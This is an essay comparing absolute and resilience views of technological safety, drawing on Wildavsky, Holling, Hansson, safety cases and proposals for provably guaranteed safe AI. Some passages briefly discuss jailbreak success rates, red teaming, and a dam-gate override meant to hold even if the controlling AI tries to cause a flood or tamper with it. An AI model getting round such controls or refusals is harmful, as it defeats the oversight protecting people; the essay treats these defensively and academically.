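# Is safety an absolute property of a powerful technology, or a form of resilience?

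## Two views of what makes a technology safe

Debates about powerful technologies, from nuclear reactors to frontier AI models (those among the most capable at a given time), contain two views of safety. The first is that a technology is safe only once someone has ruled out serious harm. The second, the resilience view, is that no technology is safe in that sense, and that safety is a society's ability to absorb failures, vary its approaches and keep its options open. The best-known statement of the resilience view is *Searching for Safety* (1988) by Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist who thought that trying to prevent every harm makes people less safe.

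A regulator who wants harm ruled out will ask for assurance before a technology goes into use and accept the resulting delay. One who trusts resilience will instead allow small trials early, expect some of them to go wrong, and spend money on the capacity to respond.

### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international bodies for people who draft technical standards, contains the usual engineering definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A tank of chlorine is a hazard however well the operators guard it, but the risk depends on how likely a leak is and how many people live nearby. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on their society's current values, and safety is freedom from risk above that level. ISO/IEC use "safe" to mean protected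 from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm, and they call it a misunderstanding to take the word to mean protected from all hazards. An earlier edition stated outright that "there can be no absolute safety," according to EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk*.

These definitions establish what engineers mean by safety, but they don't resolve the dispute. Absolute safety means excluding a specified harm, not just reducing it to a tolerable level, and someone who wants it can reply that for some harms the only tolerable risk is none. The word "recognized" also excludes hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

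Unforeseen hazards are a matter of uncertainty, meaning that nobody can assign them a reliable probability. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book and four others, Short (1990) traces the distinction between risk and uncertainty to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 used "risk" only for contingencies that people can calculate and therefore insure against. Insurers can price car accidents because there are millions of them, but nobody could have priced the first nuclear reactor that way. Short thinks the more serious public quarrels about risk are largely about uncertainty.

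### Four claims that share one phrase

Someone who demands absolute safety may be making any of four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The simplest claim is that a technology cannot cause harm. One accident refutes this claim, but years without one can hardly ever establish it, because they show only that nothing has gone wrong so far. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written within days of the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) complained that proving such a negative is expensive, since the investigator has to rule out one hypothetical after another and the possible harms are endless. The claim is much easier to defend when it concerns a single harm. A wind turbine cannot melt down, because it contains no nuclear fuel, though a falling blade could still injure someone.

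A more modest claim is that a harm has been proved impossible under stated assumptions. Suppose a railway's engineers prove that its signals never show green to two trains for the same stretch of track. Their proof assumes that the wiring matches the drawings and that drivers stop at red. If two trains collided there, the proof would still be valid, but an assumption would have been false. The engineers can check the proof mathematically, but they need inspections, tests and accident records to check whether the assumptions describe the actual railway. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If it relies on a proof, it has to cover both the proof and its assumptions.

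People also speak as if safety were a property of the technology itself, regardless of who uses it or where. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that AI researchers and companies assume this about models so routinely that they rarely state it, and that the assumption is mostly wrong. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They think email scanners and lists of blocked addresses are better defences, which work the same whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

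Their essay is about misuse. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, and they admit that a few outputs, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, are bad in any setting. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), objects to blanket statements in either direction and argues that some safety measures make sense inside the model, and others in the surrounding system or the setting of use. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since a measure inside a model can reduce danger without making the model safe everywhere. Comparing the same artefact in different settings would test the claim about artefacts. The point applies especially to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A developer who keeps a model closed can at least monitor what people ask of it and look for abuse afterwards.

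The remaining claim is that no benefit, however large, justifies the harm. The Delaney clause in American food law, which forbade most additives that cause cancer, was a rule of this kind. Citing a study by the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff, Short reports that so strict a rule proved impracticable and gave way to a working consensus on very stringent standards for substances shown to cause cancer. That history suggests the rule is hard to administer, but neither it nor any accident record could refute the moral judgment behind the rule. Evidence can show what is lost by following the rule, and a person who holds it may accept that loss. Wildavsky rejected the rule, writing in the book, "'Net benefit,' not 'no harm,' should be the criterion of choice." In the encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky call it a sign of fanaticism to subordinate every other value to health.

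A person can hold some of these claims and reject the rest. An official may grant that harm is always possible and still refuse to weigh it against profit. An engineer may prove, under stated assumptions, that a machine cannot cause a particular harm, yet the machine may become dangerous in someone else's factory. Wildavsky's complaint about endless hypotheticals seriously weakens the claim that harm is impossible. It weakens the engineer's proof much less, because the engineer has said in advance which hypotheticals the proof leaves out.

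### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Wildavsky divided policies toward danger into two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means preventing harmful events from starting, and he associated it with slow, central regulation of trials. In the 1979 letter, he described resilience as the capacity to respond to the unexpected by overcoming difficulties after they occur, and he associated it with fast, decentralized trial and error. Most later uses of "resilience" fit a wider definition, the ability to absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, including unforeseen harm.

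He argued that people learn how a technology fails by using it, and that first models are rarely reliable. If every trial required a guarantee against error, he thought, the steam engine would never have been allowed. There would be fewer trials, fewer mistakes to learn from, and more faults left in the technology already in use.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky write that to anticipate well, officials must know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires much less foresight but much more in reserve: wealth, knowledge, communication, and organizations that can turn to an unexpected problem. Money spent guarding against imagined dangers is unavailable when a real one appears.

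Wildavsky also argued in the letter that guarding against everything is expensive, so it favours large organizations, drives out small ones, and leaves a society with one uniform response. He accepted that this kind of anticipation would make significant accidents less likely. But he expected that an unforeseen accident would be more likely to become a catastrophe, because the same mistake would be everywhere and the reserves would be gone. Researchers could in principle test this claim against accident records.

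By 1988 he had added what he called the rule of sacrifice, the idea that the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks and sometimes failing. His examples are competing firms and backup components. Both divide risk but, as he noted, only if a part and its backup fail independently. When several safeguards fail for one shared reason, it is called a common-cause failure. Short warns that large systems with closely coupled parts are prone to accidents that defeat the backups.

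Wildavsky never recommended resilience alone. He wrote in 1979 that relying on it entirely would overload the capacity to respond, and he favoured preparing in advance for the most likely or most dangerous evils. In the book, by Short's account, he preferred anticipation when people can predict the change and also know what to do about it. He leaned toward resilience when only one of these conditions holds, and thought it clearly better when neither does. Lodge (2009), writing on the public management of risk, similarly treats anticipation and resilience as matters of degree, such as how much defence to build against natural disasters and how much to rely on dealing with the aftermath.

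The severity of a danger also matters, separately from how much is known about it. According to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had imagined a society that believed the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, and concluded that its members would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Tests based on knowledge and severity usually agree, but they conflict when a danger would be beyond recovery and nobody can predict it well or knows how to prevent it. In that case, lack of knowledge favours resilience, while the size of the loss favours anticipation. Many fears about advanced AI concern this kind of danger, so Wildavsky's theory gives less guidance on them than its confident tone suggests.

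Short admired the book but disputed much of it. Wildavsky had argued that since society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, often through public health monitoring that governments had set up in anticipation. Longer lives are therefore evidence for both anticipation and trial and error. Wildavsky's comparison of rich and poor countries has the same problem, because rich countries both experiment more and inspect more. Short also objected that trial and error spreads its benefits widely but may harm people who never agreed to the trial, and that it depends on companies acting on their mistakes even when concealing them is cheaper.

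### Returning quickly and persisting

Some years earlier, the ecologist Holling (1973) had given "resilience" a more exact meaning. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* distinguished it from stability, which his colleagues tended to treat as the same property. Stability is the ability of a system to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a more stable system returns faster and fluctuates less. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among the system's parts. Holling pictured the state of a system as moving in a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. The slope of the sides determines how quickly the state returns to the bottom. How hard a push it can take before it leaves for good depends on the size of the region from which it still returns and the height of the lowest point of the gap.

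The spruce-fir forests of eastern Canada are resilient but not stable. Between the early 1700s and Holling's day, they had six outbreaks of spruce budworm, an insect that destroyed the mature balsam fir. These fluctuations preserved the forest because, between outbreaks, the fir crowded the spruce and birch, which would have disappeared if the budworm had not periodically cut the fir back.

Lake Michigan had the opposite combination. The trout catch stayed near six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then collapsed almost to nothing by the 1950s. Holling cites one explanation, the arrival of the sea lamprey, a predator that was still very rare at the time of the collapse. Decades of fishing had already reduced the population's resilience, with no obvious sign of trouble in the catch, and he thought some other unexpected event would have caused a collapse if the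 lamprey had not come.

Holling later named the two properties in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). Engineering resilience is how well a system resists disturbance and how quickly it returns to its previous state, while ecological resilience is how large a disturbance it can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system. The distinction matters for any claim that a society is resilient to AI failures, because the speed at which a service recovers from an outage is a measure of engineering resilience and is of little use for estimating how large a shock the society could absorb.

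Holling's cases do not show that tight control always ends badly. He conceded in 1973 that few systems had long records and that some badly disturbed ones had recovered completely. In 1996 he gave a counterexample. Cold-blooded land animals survive a range of internal temperatures of about 40 degrees centigrade, while birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature closely, survive a range of only about 20. Control has made them more fragile in this one respect, yet they have been extraordinarily successful. A society might likewise flourish while accepting rigid prevention in one area.

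### Resilience, diversity and open options

The resilience view usually appears alongside two related ideas, diversity and option value. Diversity is variety among components, methods or institutions, meant to keep them from failing together. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more, which decision theorists can calculate under suitable assumptions. Wildavsky's letter combines all three ideas. He wanted a variety of energy sources so that the country could respond to surprises, and he wanted future generations to have the resources to decide for themselves.

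Diversity and resilience often go together. In the African grasslands that Holling described in 1996, wild herds grazed hard and moved on, which preserved both the productive grasses and the deep-rooted ones that survive drought. Ranchers who kept cattle at a steady, moderate level favoured the productive grasses. This raised output but reduced variety, so a drought that the land would once have absorbed could let woody shrubs take over. But diversity does not guarantee stability. Holling reports a mathematical result by the ecologist Robert May that complex systems assembled at random are in general less stable than simpler ones, and never more stable.

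A hypothetical hospital network shows that a system can have one of recovery, diversity and open options without having the others. Suppose every hospital runs the same scheduling program and has staff who can restore it within an hour of a crash. The network recovers well, but it is completely uniform, so one flaw can stop every hospital at once. Now suppose the hospitals use ten different AI schedulers but have dismissed the staff and discarded the procedures they would need to schedule without AI. A flaw in one program leaves nine running, but if the managers later decide that AI scheduling was a mistake, they cannot go back. They have suffered an irreversible loss, meaning that nobody can restore the earlier choices, and the network is in lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer change an arrangement, good or bad. A network that tries a single program on a contract it can end next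 month has kept its options open but has no diversity.

Resilience can even produce lock-in. Holling noted that shrubs and trees such as mesquite displaced the grass on cattle land in the American West, and that in a 17-year experiment, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back once these plants had taken most of the moisture. By his definition, the thicket is resilient. But persistence is worth having only in a state that people want to keep, and ecology cannot determine whether they want it.

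The evidence on these claims comes from conceptual analysis, mathematics, decision models, arguments about humanity's long-term future, experiments, accident records, incidents with AI systems and policy debates. A proof can support ruling out a harm under stated assumptions, and an accident record can show how often such assumptions fail. Neither can determine how much benefit a society should give up to avoid a harm.

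## What philosophers and engineers mean by safe

ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk above a tolerable level, but the word also refers to several other concepts. In *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), the philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson distinguished absolute from relative safety and objective from subjective safety. They also argued that judging safety requires considering how much people know, as well as the harm and its probability.

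### Absolute and relative safety

People are safe from a harm in the absolute sense only when there is no risk of it, and in the relative sense when the risk is low enough. Tap water, for example, is safe in the relative sense because the supplier treats and tests it and hardly anyone falls ill, but it is not safe in the absolute sense because a cracked pipe could always let in bacteria.

Both senses occur in aviation. Some writers have defined safety as the absence of accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, which the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen reproduces, requires only that people reduce the risks to an acceptable level and control them.

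Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) studied everyday language in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*. They found that people often use the comparative "safer", and took this as evidence against an all-or-nothing concept of safety. The evidence is weak because "safer" could mean "closer to safe", just as people call one glass emptier than another although an empty glass has nothing in it. Someone who demands absolute safety is not misusing the word, but may be asking for something that no technology can provide.

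The other distinction is between subjective safety, which depends on what a person believes, and objective safety, which depends only on how things are. *Risk and uncertainty*, a textbook chapter published by Oxford University Press, makes the same distinction for risk and notes that a gap between subjective and objective risk often causes tension between engineers and the public. A purely subjective concept of safety is hard to defend, because a family asleep above a gas leak would count as safe as long as nobody had noticed the leak.

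Möller (2005) concluded in *Analysing Safety* that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable because every evaluation of risk is an estimate. Nobody can check a bridge against its true probability of collapse, for example. He proposed an intersubjective concept instead, based on judgments that people can share and check, and thought this was as close to objectivity as possible.

### Why harm and probability are not enough

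Engineers often calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people is the same risk as certainly killing one person, because the expected number of deaths is one in both cases.

The measure omits how reliable the estimate is. Suppose two bridges have the same estimated chance of collapse, one in 100,000 a year, and would kill the same number of people if they fell. The first bridge's estimate comes from thousands of similar bridges that have stood for decades. The second bridge is made of a new material, and its estimate comes from a computer model that nobody has tested against a real collapse. Their calculated risks are identical, yet most people would call the older design safer. Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), concludes from engineering practice that safety must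 include reducing uncertainty as well as risk.

Möller drew the political conclusion that the public need not follow whoever knows a risk better, since an expert can know far more than the public about a new material and still know very little. People often call the public irrational for rejecting risks that experts accept because they assume it should follow those who know more.

One can reasonably object to including uncertainty in the concept of safety. If engineers test a new bridge for ten years and find nothing wrong, the bridge has not changed. On an objective concept of safety, they have discovered that it was safe all along, whereas on Möller's concept it has become safer. The objective description seems more natural for the bridge, but someone deciding today whether to cross can act only on what people know today.

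Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, replied that safety is the antonym of risk after all, provided that risk includes uncertainty about the consequences. In *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, he counts among the field's myths the ideas that risk equals expected value and that probabilities can express risk. The Society for Risk Analysis also treats safety as the antonym of risk in its 2018 glossary.

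This part of the dispute is largely about words. Möller and his colleagues keep a narrow definition of risk and include uncertainty in their definition of safety, while Aven includes it in his definition of risk, and both would rank the two bridges the same way. The choice of words matters mainly when a regulator uses the narrow formula and then reports the result as a full measure of safety. Neither definition determines how low a risk must be before people may call something safe rather than just safer.

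### Hansson's four design principles

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, approached the concept through what engineers do. He identified four principles that are common to many fields.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it. For example, a builder uses fireproof materials rather than carefully controlling the temperature around flammable ones, and a chemist runs a reaction at low pressure rather than building a stronger vessel. This is the closest ordinary engineering comes to absolute safety, but it removes only the hazard the designer had in mind, and the replacement may have hazards of its own.

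Safety factors give a structure more strength than it should need. A bridge with a safety factor of two is calculated to carry twice its maximum expected load. Hansson lists five things the extra strength is meant to compensate for: heavier loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probabilities, but they have too little data on extreme values. Two standard probability curves, the gamma and the lognormal, may fit the same test results equally well but give very different probabilities of a very weak piece of steel. The other three items are mistakes in the theory or its use, and Hansson doubts that a calculation could be adjusted for the possibility that it is wrong.

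Negative feedback makes a system shut itself down when a device fails or an operator loses control. A boiler's safety valve releases steam when the pressure rises too high, and a train's dead man's handle stops the train if the driver falls asleep.

The last principle is to have multiple independent barriers, so that if one fails, the next is still intact. In the Swedish plan for nuclear waste, a copper canister holds the waste, bentonite clay surrounds the canister, and both lie in deep rock chosen to slow any leak. Hansson says that the usual standards of probabilistic risk analysis would not require all of these barriers. The extra ones are justified because the canister might fail for a reason the analysts left out. They help only if the same cause does not also defeat the clay and the rock, which is the problem of common-cause failure that Short raised against Wildavsky's backups.

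Engineers who follow these principles can both prevent harm and absorb it. In Hansson's description, a typical chain of barriers starts with measures that prevent an accident, continues with measures that limit its consequences, and ends with rescue services. Wildavsky treated anticipation and resilience as competing for the same money. They may compete in a national budget, but a ship designer normally pays for both a strong hull and lifeboats.

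### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

The *Titanic* had sixteen compartments meant to be watertight and could stay afloat with four of them flooded. People believed it was unsinkable, so it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. About 1,500 people died when it sank in 1912.

Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the probability of sinking extremely low, and the lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they are expected to save. That money could save many more lives elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should keep the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong, and if they are, the result may be disastrous.

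Invented numbers help to test this reason. Suppose the lifeboats cost $10 million and would save 1,000 people if the ship sank, and the analysts put its lifetime chance of sinking at one in 100,000. The lifeboats then save an expected 0.01 lives, at $1 billion per life. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is badly mistaken, in which case the ship has a 10 percent chance of sinking. The overall chance of sinking rises to about one in 1,000, the expected number of lives saved rises to about one, and the cost per life falls to about $10 million.

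Even a small doubt about the analysis can therefore outweigh its result, and to that extent Hansson is right. But the engineer reached this conclusion with another cost-benefit calculation, using a probability that accounts for the doubt. Someone who prefers such calculations could say that the first analysts made an ordinary mistake, and that the example gives no reason to go beyond probabilities.

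Hansson would answer that nobody can justify the figures of 1 percent and 10 percent. That is often true, but his argument then sets no limit on how many safeguards to add. The calculations behind the lifeboats may also be wrong, which would seem to justify a second set, and then an escort ship. The first set differs from these additions because it is cheap compared with the ship, it works whatever caused the ship to sink, and without it the passengers would have no protection left. A second set would add much less, and its weight could make the ship less stable. His reason therefore supports keeping a last barrier of a different kind against a disaster, but not adding barriers indefinitely.

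### Tolerable risk and safety cases

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) write that the dominant concept of safety in industry is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm, which is close to ISO/IEC's concept. They find it in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. They add that the acceptable level of risk varies with the industry and the application, and that choosing it involves a value judgment.

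Some philosophers object that ISO/IEC's definition confuses safety with acceptability. People accept risks partly because of the benefits. A firefighter who enters a burning house to rescue a child takes a risk that many would accept, but the house is not safe, and it does not become safer if there are two children inside. The definition is useful to a regulator, who has to decide which risks to allow. But an official who uses it to declare a product safe is both estimating the risk and judging whether people should tolerate it, and a critic may accept the estimate but reject the judgment.

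People can also disagree about which harms count. Hansson notes that the public holds engineers responsible if a bridge collapses, but not usually if someone dives from it or commits a crime in its dark corners. Fearnley and Habli argue that the list of harms has grown in AI, though they don't say whether this is good or bad overall. Safety engineers traditionally dealt with damage to health, property and the environment, whereas writers on AI safety now include systemic injustice, threats to human existence and milder harms to mental wellbeing. Two people may therefore agree about how a chatbot behaves but disagree about whether it is safe, because they count different harms.

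A safety case makes these choices explicit. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes it as an argument that a system is safe in a specific application and a defined operating environment. The paper's example is a humanoid robot, which would need separate safety cases for a care home and a factory. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the designers need to limit the force of its grip and make the control software highly reliable. In a factory, the people in danger are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important measure may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

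Some standards allow engineers to analyse a component apart from any particular use. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the rear axle and each front wheel. Analysing the motor for every arrangement was more complicated than analysing it for one actual car. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor does.

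### Vision Zero

A goal of zero harm can make sense, so tolerable risk is not the only workable concept of safety. The Swedish Parliament adopted such a goal in 1997 under the name Vision Zero, with the long-term aim that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. The legislators did not claim that driving could be free of risk, and they did not try to eliminate accidents that cause only light injuries or property damage.

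This made collisions less important than their consequences. Road planners replaced intersections with roundabouts, where cars may still collide but do so more slowly and at less dangerous angles. They cleared boulders and trees from roadsides, since some drivers will always leave the road. They also built three-lane roads with a barrier between the two directions of traffic, a design that reduces deaths by around 80 percent. Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019, but cars and other things also changed over those years, so the totals cannot show how much of the fall was due to the policy.

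Supporters of zero goals argue that any other target excuses some of the harm. If a company with 100 workers aims for no more than two serious injuries a year, each worker may conclude that his own injury would be acceptable. This argument is stronger as a claim about motivation than as one about logic, because a manager can expect two injuries without approving of either. Still, Vision Zero weakens the assumption that an absolute goal requires preventing every accident. The Swedish planners refused to accept any deaths in exchange for mobility, and they pursued that goal largely by designing roads on which people survive their mistakes.

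### Can a component be safe?

All of these definitions leave open what kind of thing "safe" describes. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, bases her account in *Safety III* (2020) on systems theory and regards safety as a property of a whole system in its context. A hypothetical office building shows why this might be so. Its fire alarm unlocks the doors by sending them an electrical signal, and its security system locks them whenever the power fails. Each device works as its designer intended, so an inspector who tested them separately would find no fault in either, but a fire that cut the power would trap people inside.

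*Safe by design* (2020), written by a software engineer, compares Nancy Leveson's view of safety with that of resilience engineering, a field that studies how organizations cope with surprises. According to the paper, Leveson expects the design to contain controls that eliminate or mitigate every hazard, so she sees any accident as evidence of a design error. Many people in resilience engineering reply that design alone cannot make a system safe. Both schools think the system is the right thing to examine, but they disagree about whether its designers can foresee enough to make it safe.

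After an MIT workshop on STAMP, Leveson's model of how accidents happen, Jeffrey Snover applied her approach to AI in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*. He describes an application that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". He argues that the system around the model prevents it from doing anything else, however intelligent it is. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), the Harvard institute where he is a fellow, quotes his advice: "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are." The example shows that a surrounding system can make a component harmless, as long as the limit on outputs holds. The example is less useful for an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, because restricting the agent to two words would also remove the reason for using it.

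Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about misuse. Besides the phishing email, *AI safety is not a model property* uses disinformation as an example, citing research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that refused to write anything false could still produce accurate news summaries, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards.

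They also discuss sexual images made without the subject's consent. A model cannot tell whether the person consented, so a developer can block such images only by blocking all nudity. Many developers do this and consider it worthwhile, whereas hardly anyone would accept a model that refused to write emails. The decision in both cases depends on the value of the harmless uses that a developer has to give up. The essay's title is therefore too strong, because a developer can make a model unable or unwilling to contribute to some harms in almost any setting, sometimes while giving up little of value.

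The phishing example also depends on the model having access only to the email. If a criminal also asked an agent to build the fake login page, the agent would have access to the malicious content. More context does not guarantee a correct judgment, but it weakens the argument that one is impossible.

Leveson could accept Cullen O'Keefe's May 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, because it is about where to intervene and does not treat safety as belonging to the model alone.

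### Whether something can be safe without a standard

David Manheim traces the confusion further back, to the lack of any standard that a model could fail. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compares language models with metal rods, which an engineer can rate for a certain load, duration and temperature range, then test and reject if they bend too far. Nobody has a comparable specification of what a language model must and must not do, or where people may use it. Manheim argues that testing a model's safety is meaningless until there is one, and that a developer who releases a model without saying what it is safe for has released an unsafe model.

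A commenter objected that a rod which meets a standard would be just as strong if the standard had never existed. Using the rod in a car without a standard might be foolish, the commenter argued, but the car would be no less safe. The commenter added that passing a test shows little unless the standard is reasonable. This repeats the earlier disagreement about the untested bridge, because the commenter uses "safe" to describe how the rod will behave, while Manheim uses it to describe what someone has established about the rod. Manheim's argument is convincing as a limit on what developers are entitled to claim, but much less convincing as a description of the model.

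In a later exchange, *AI safety “thought” is more-or-less evenly distributed*, Manheim said that he considers evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, a great idea. Using them implies that the model could do badly, which was his point. This is easier to accept than the post's remark about meaningless testing, because testers who find that a model gives instructions for making a poison have learned something even if nobody has written a standard.

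McDermid and colleagues try to connect these tests with traditional engineering. They use "downstream safety" for the assessment of a system where it is used, and "upstream safety" for the assessment of a general model's capabilities and safeguards. A downstream engineer may require fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. When the paper was written, upstream testers were reporting that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, succeeded in tens of percent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues point out that nobody can say whether such a rate is acceptable without knowing what the model is for.

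McDermid and colleagues would like upstream testers to list the ways a model goes wrong, which downstream engineers could interpret for a particular use. If a model performs worse on data unlike its training data, for example, the engineers of a self-driving car would ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to cause a crash. McDermid and colleagues present this as a research programme, and the methods for much of it do not exist yet.

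One kind of upstream argument does treat safety as a property of the model. Some proposed safety cases for AI rest on inability, the claim that a model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. Because this claim covers all such settings, there is no need to analyse them one by one. McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone can support it well without understanding how the model works internally, and it becomes harder to make as models become more capable.

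### What remains of the four claims

Absolute safety is a legitimate concept, so the claim that a technology cannot cause harm is coherent. Inherently safe design can sometimes make that claim true of a specific harm. Engineers would still want something besides a proof that a harm is impossible under stated assumptions, because the theory behind the proof may be mistaken. Several of the reasons Hansson lists for using safety factors are ways this can happen.

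The claim that safety is a property of the artefact is not true in general, as the care-home robot and the hot-dog application show. It is true when a model lacks an ability that every realistic route to the harm requires. It is also true in the weaker sense that changing a model can make many systems safer at once.

Conceptual analysis does not settle whether a society should refuse a harm, however large the benefit. For a particular AI system, that depends on what people would lose by going without it and whether they could recover if it failed. Möller and Aven disagree about words, and they could resolve that disagreement without knowing either of these things.

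## What mathematics can prove about safety

Some AI researchers hope to prove that advanced AI systems will not cause harm under stated assumptions, while others claim to have proved that this is impossible. Both positions depend on what the theorems cover.

### The case for guarantees

In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed an approach they called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

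Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam 10 metres high, and the engineers want to prove that water will never flow over the top. In their world model, the water rises by at most 0.2 metres an hour and always falls when the gates are fully open. They add an override that measures the level once an hour and, if it is 9.5 metres or more, holds the gates fully open for the next hour. Otherwise the AI can move the gates as it likes. After a reading below 9.5 metres, the water stays below 9.7 metres for the next hour. After any other reading, it falls. If the water starts below 9.5 metres, it can therefore never reach 9.7.

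This proof covers every sequence of commands the AI might send, even though the engineers know nothing about how the AI works. It holds even if the AI is trying to flood the valley, as long as the AI cannot tamper with the override. It also addresses Wildavsky's complaint about endless hypotheticals, because it covers infinitely many of them at once.

David Dalrymple wanted guarantees like this for far more complicated systems when he started a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he argued that the usual tests of AI models give little assurance. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. Even if they find no problem, a user may still phrase a request in a way that no tester tried. Users also build software that calls a model repeatedly,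 which greatly increases the number of conditions to test. Red teaming has a similar limit, because even ingenious people cannot try everything.

He wanted a guarantee of this form:

For every starting condition C in the family I, the probability that the system behaves unsafely is at most p.

The family I contains every condition that could plausibly hold where the system will work. The guarantee has to hold in each condition separately, so a good average cannot make up for a terrible result in a rare one. It also doesn't require knowing how likely each condition is. If the dam's engineers cannot estimate the probability of a record flood, they can still include the flood in I. This deals with part of what Frank Knight called uncertainty, but it doesn't protect against a condition that nobody thought to include.

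Dalrymple called his proposed method a gatekeeper. AI models would help human experts write the world model and the specification, and other AI models would search for a proof. People would not have to trust the models that searched, because a small program that engineers had already verified would check the proof. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. He also wanted the system to compare incoming data with the world model while it ran. In one design he cites, the verifier confirms before each action that a backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If it cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over, so even this plan for prevention includes a way to recover.

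The specification is harder to check than the proof. One of Dalrymple's example specifications requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI harms anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This limits only the chance that there is at least one victim, so an accident that kills a million people counts the same as one that injures a single person. It would also allow the AI to ignore people it could easily have rescued. Proving that the AI meets the specification would fix neither problem. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference, distinguishes verification, "did I build the system right?", from validation, "did I build the right system?" Mathematics can answer the first question, but the second is partly about what people want.

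### What a proof about real software covers

The best-known proof about working software concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use the memory and the processor, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. In 2009 seL4's developers completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code always behave as a precise specification requires. The kernel therefore cannot crash because of a programming error in that code, whatever input it receives.

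The developers had to assume that the hardware worked, that a few hundred lines of hand-written assembly code were correct, and that the compiler correctly translated the C code into instructions for the processor. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, so engineers can sometimes replace an assumption with another proof. They cannot do this for every assumption, because a proof about a chip applies to a description of the chip, and the real chip may have a manufacturing defect.

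The specification behind the 2009 proof covers what the kernel does but not how long it takes, so the proof doesn't rule out an attacker working out a secret by timing the processor. A correct kernel also doesn't make other programs correct, so a drone with a verified kernel may still fly into a hill if its navigation program has the wrong map.

Systems with such proofs have nonetheless withstood serious attempts to break them. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, issued by ARIA in May 2026, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained red teaming in a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency. The test systems included a manned helicopter. These results are evidence for the assumptions as well as the proofs, since skilled attackers would have looked for any false assumption.

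A frontier AI model is much harder to verify than seL4. The seL4 kernel is small, its developers designed it with the proof in mind, and they could write down what it should do. Training sets the parameters of a large neural network without anyone choosing them individually, and, as Manheim complained, nobody has a comparable specification for a language model. Ammann notes that the effort of proof has historically scaled badly with system size. Even for a neural network that controls a power grid, it may not be feasible to find a conventional proof that the grid stays stable.

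A more practical use of proofs is to verify the ordinary software around a model, like the override on the dam. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank work on AI security by importance. It places formal verification of security properties ninth in its top ten, and describes this as building provable mechanisms against specific dangerous actions, such as unauthorized exfiltration, in which an AI sends protected data out of a system. This is a much smaller goal than proving an AI safe, and seL4 is a precedent for it.

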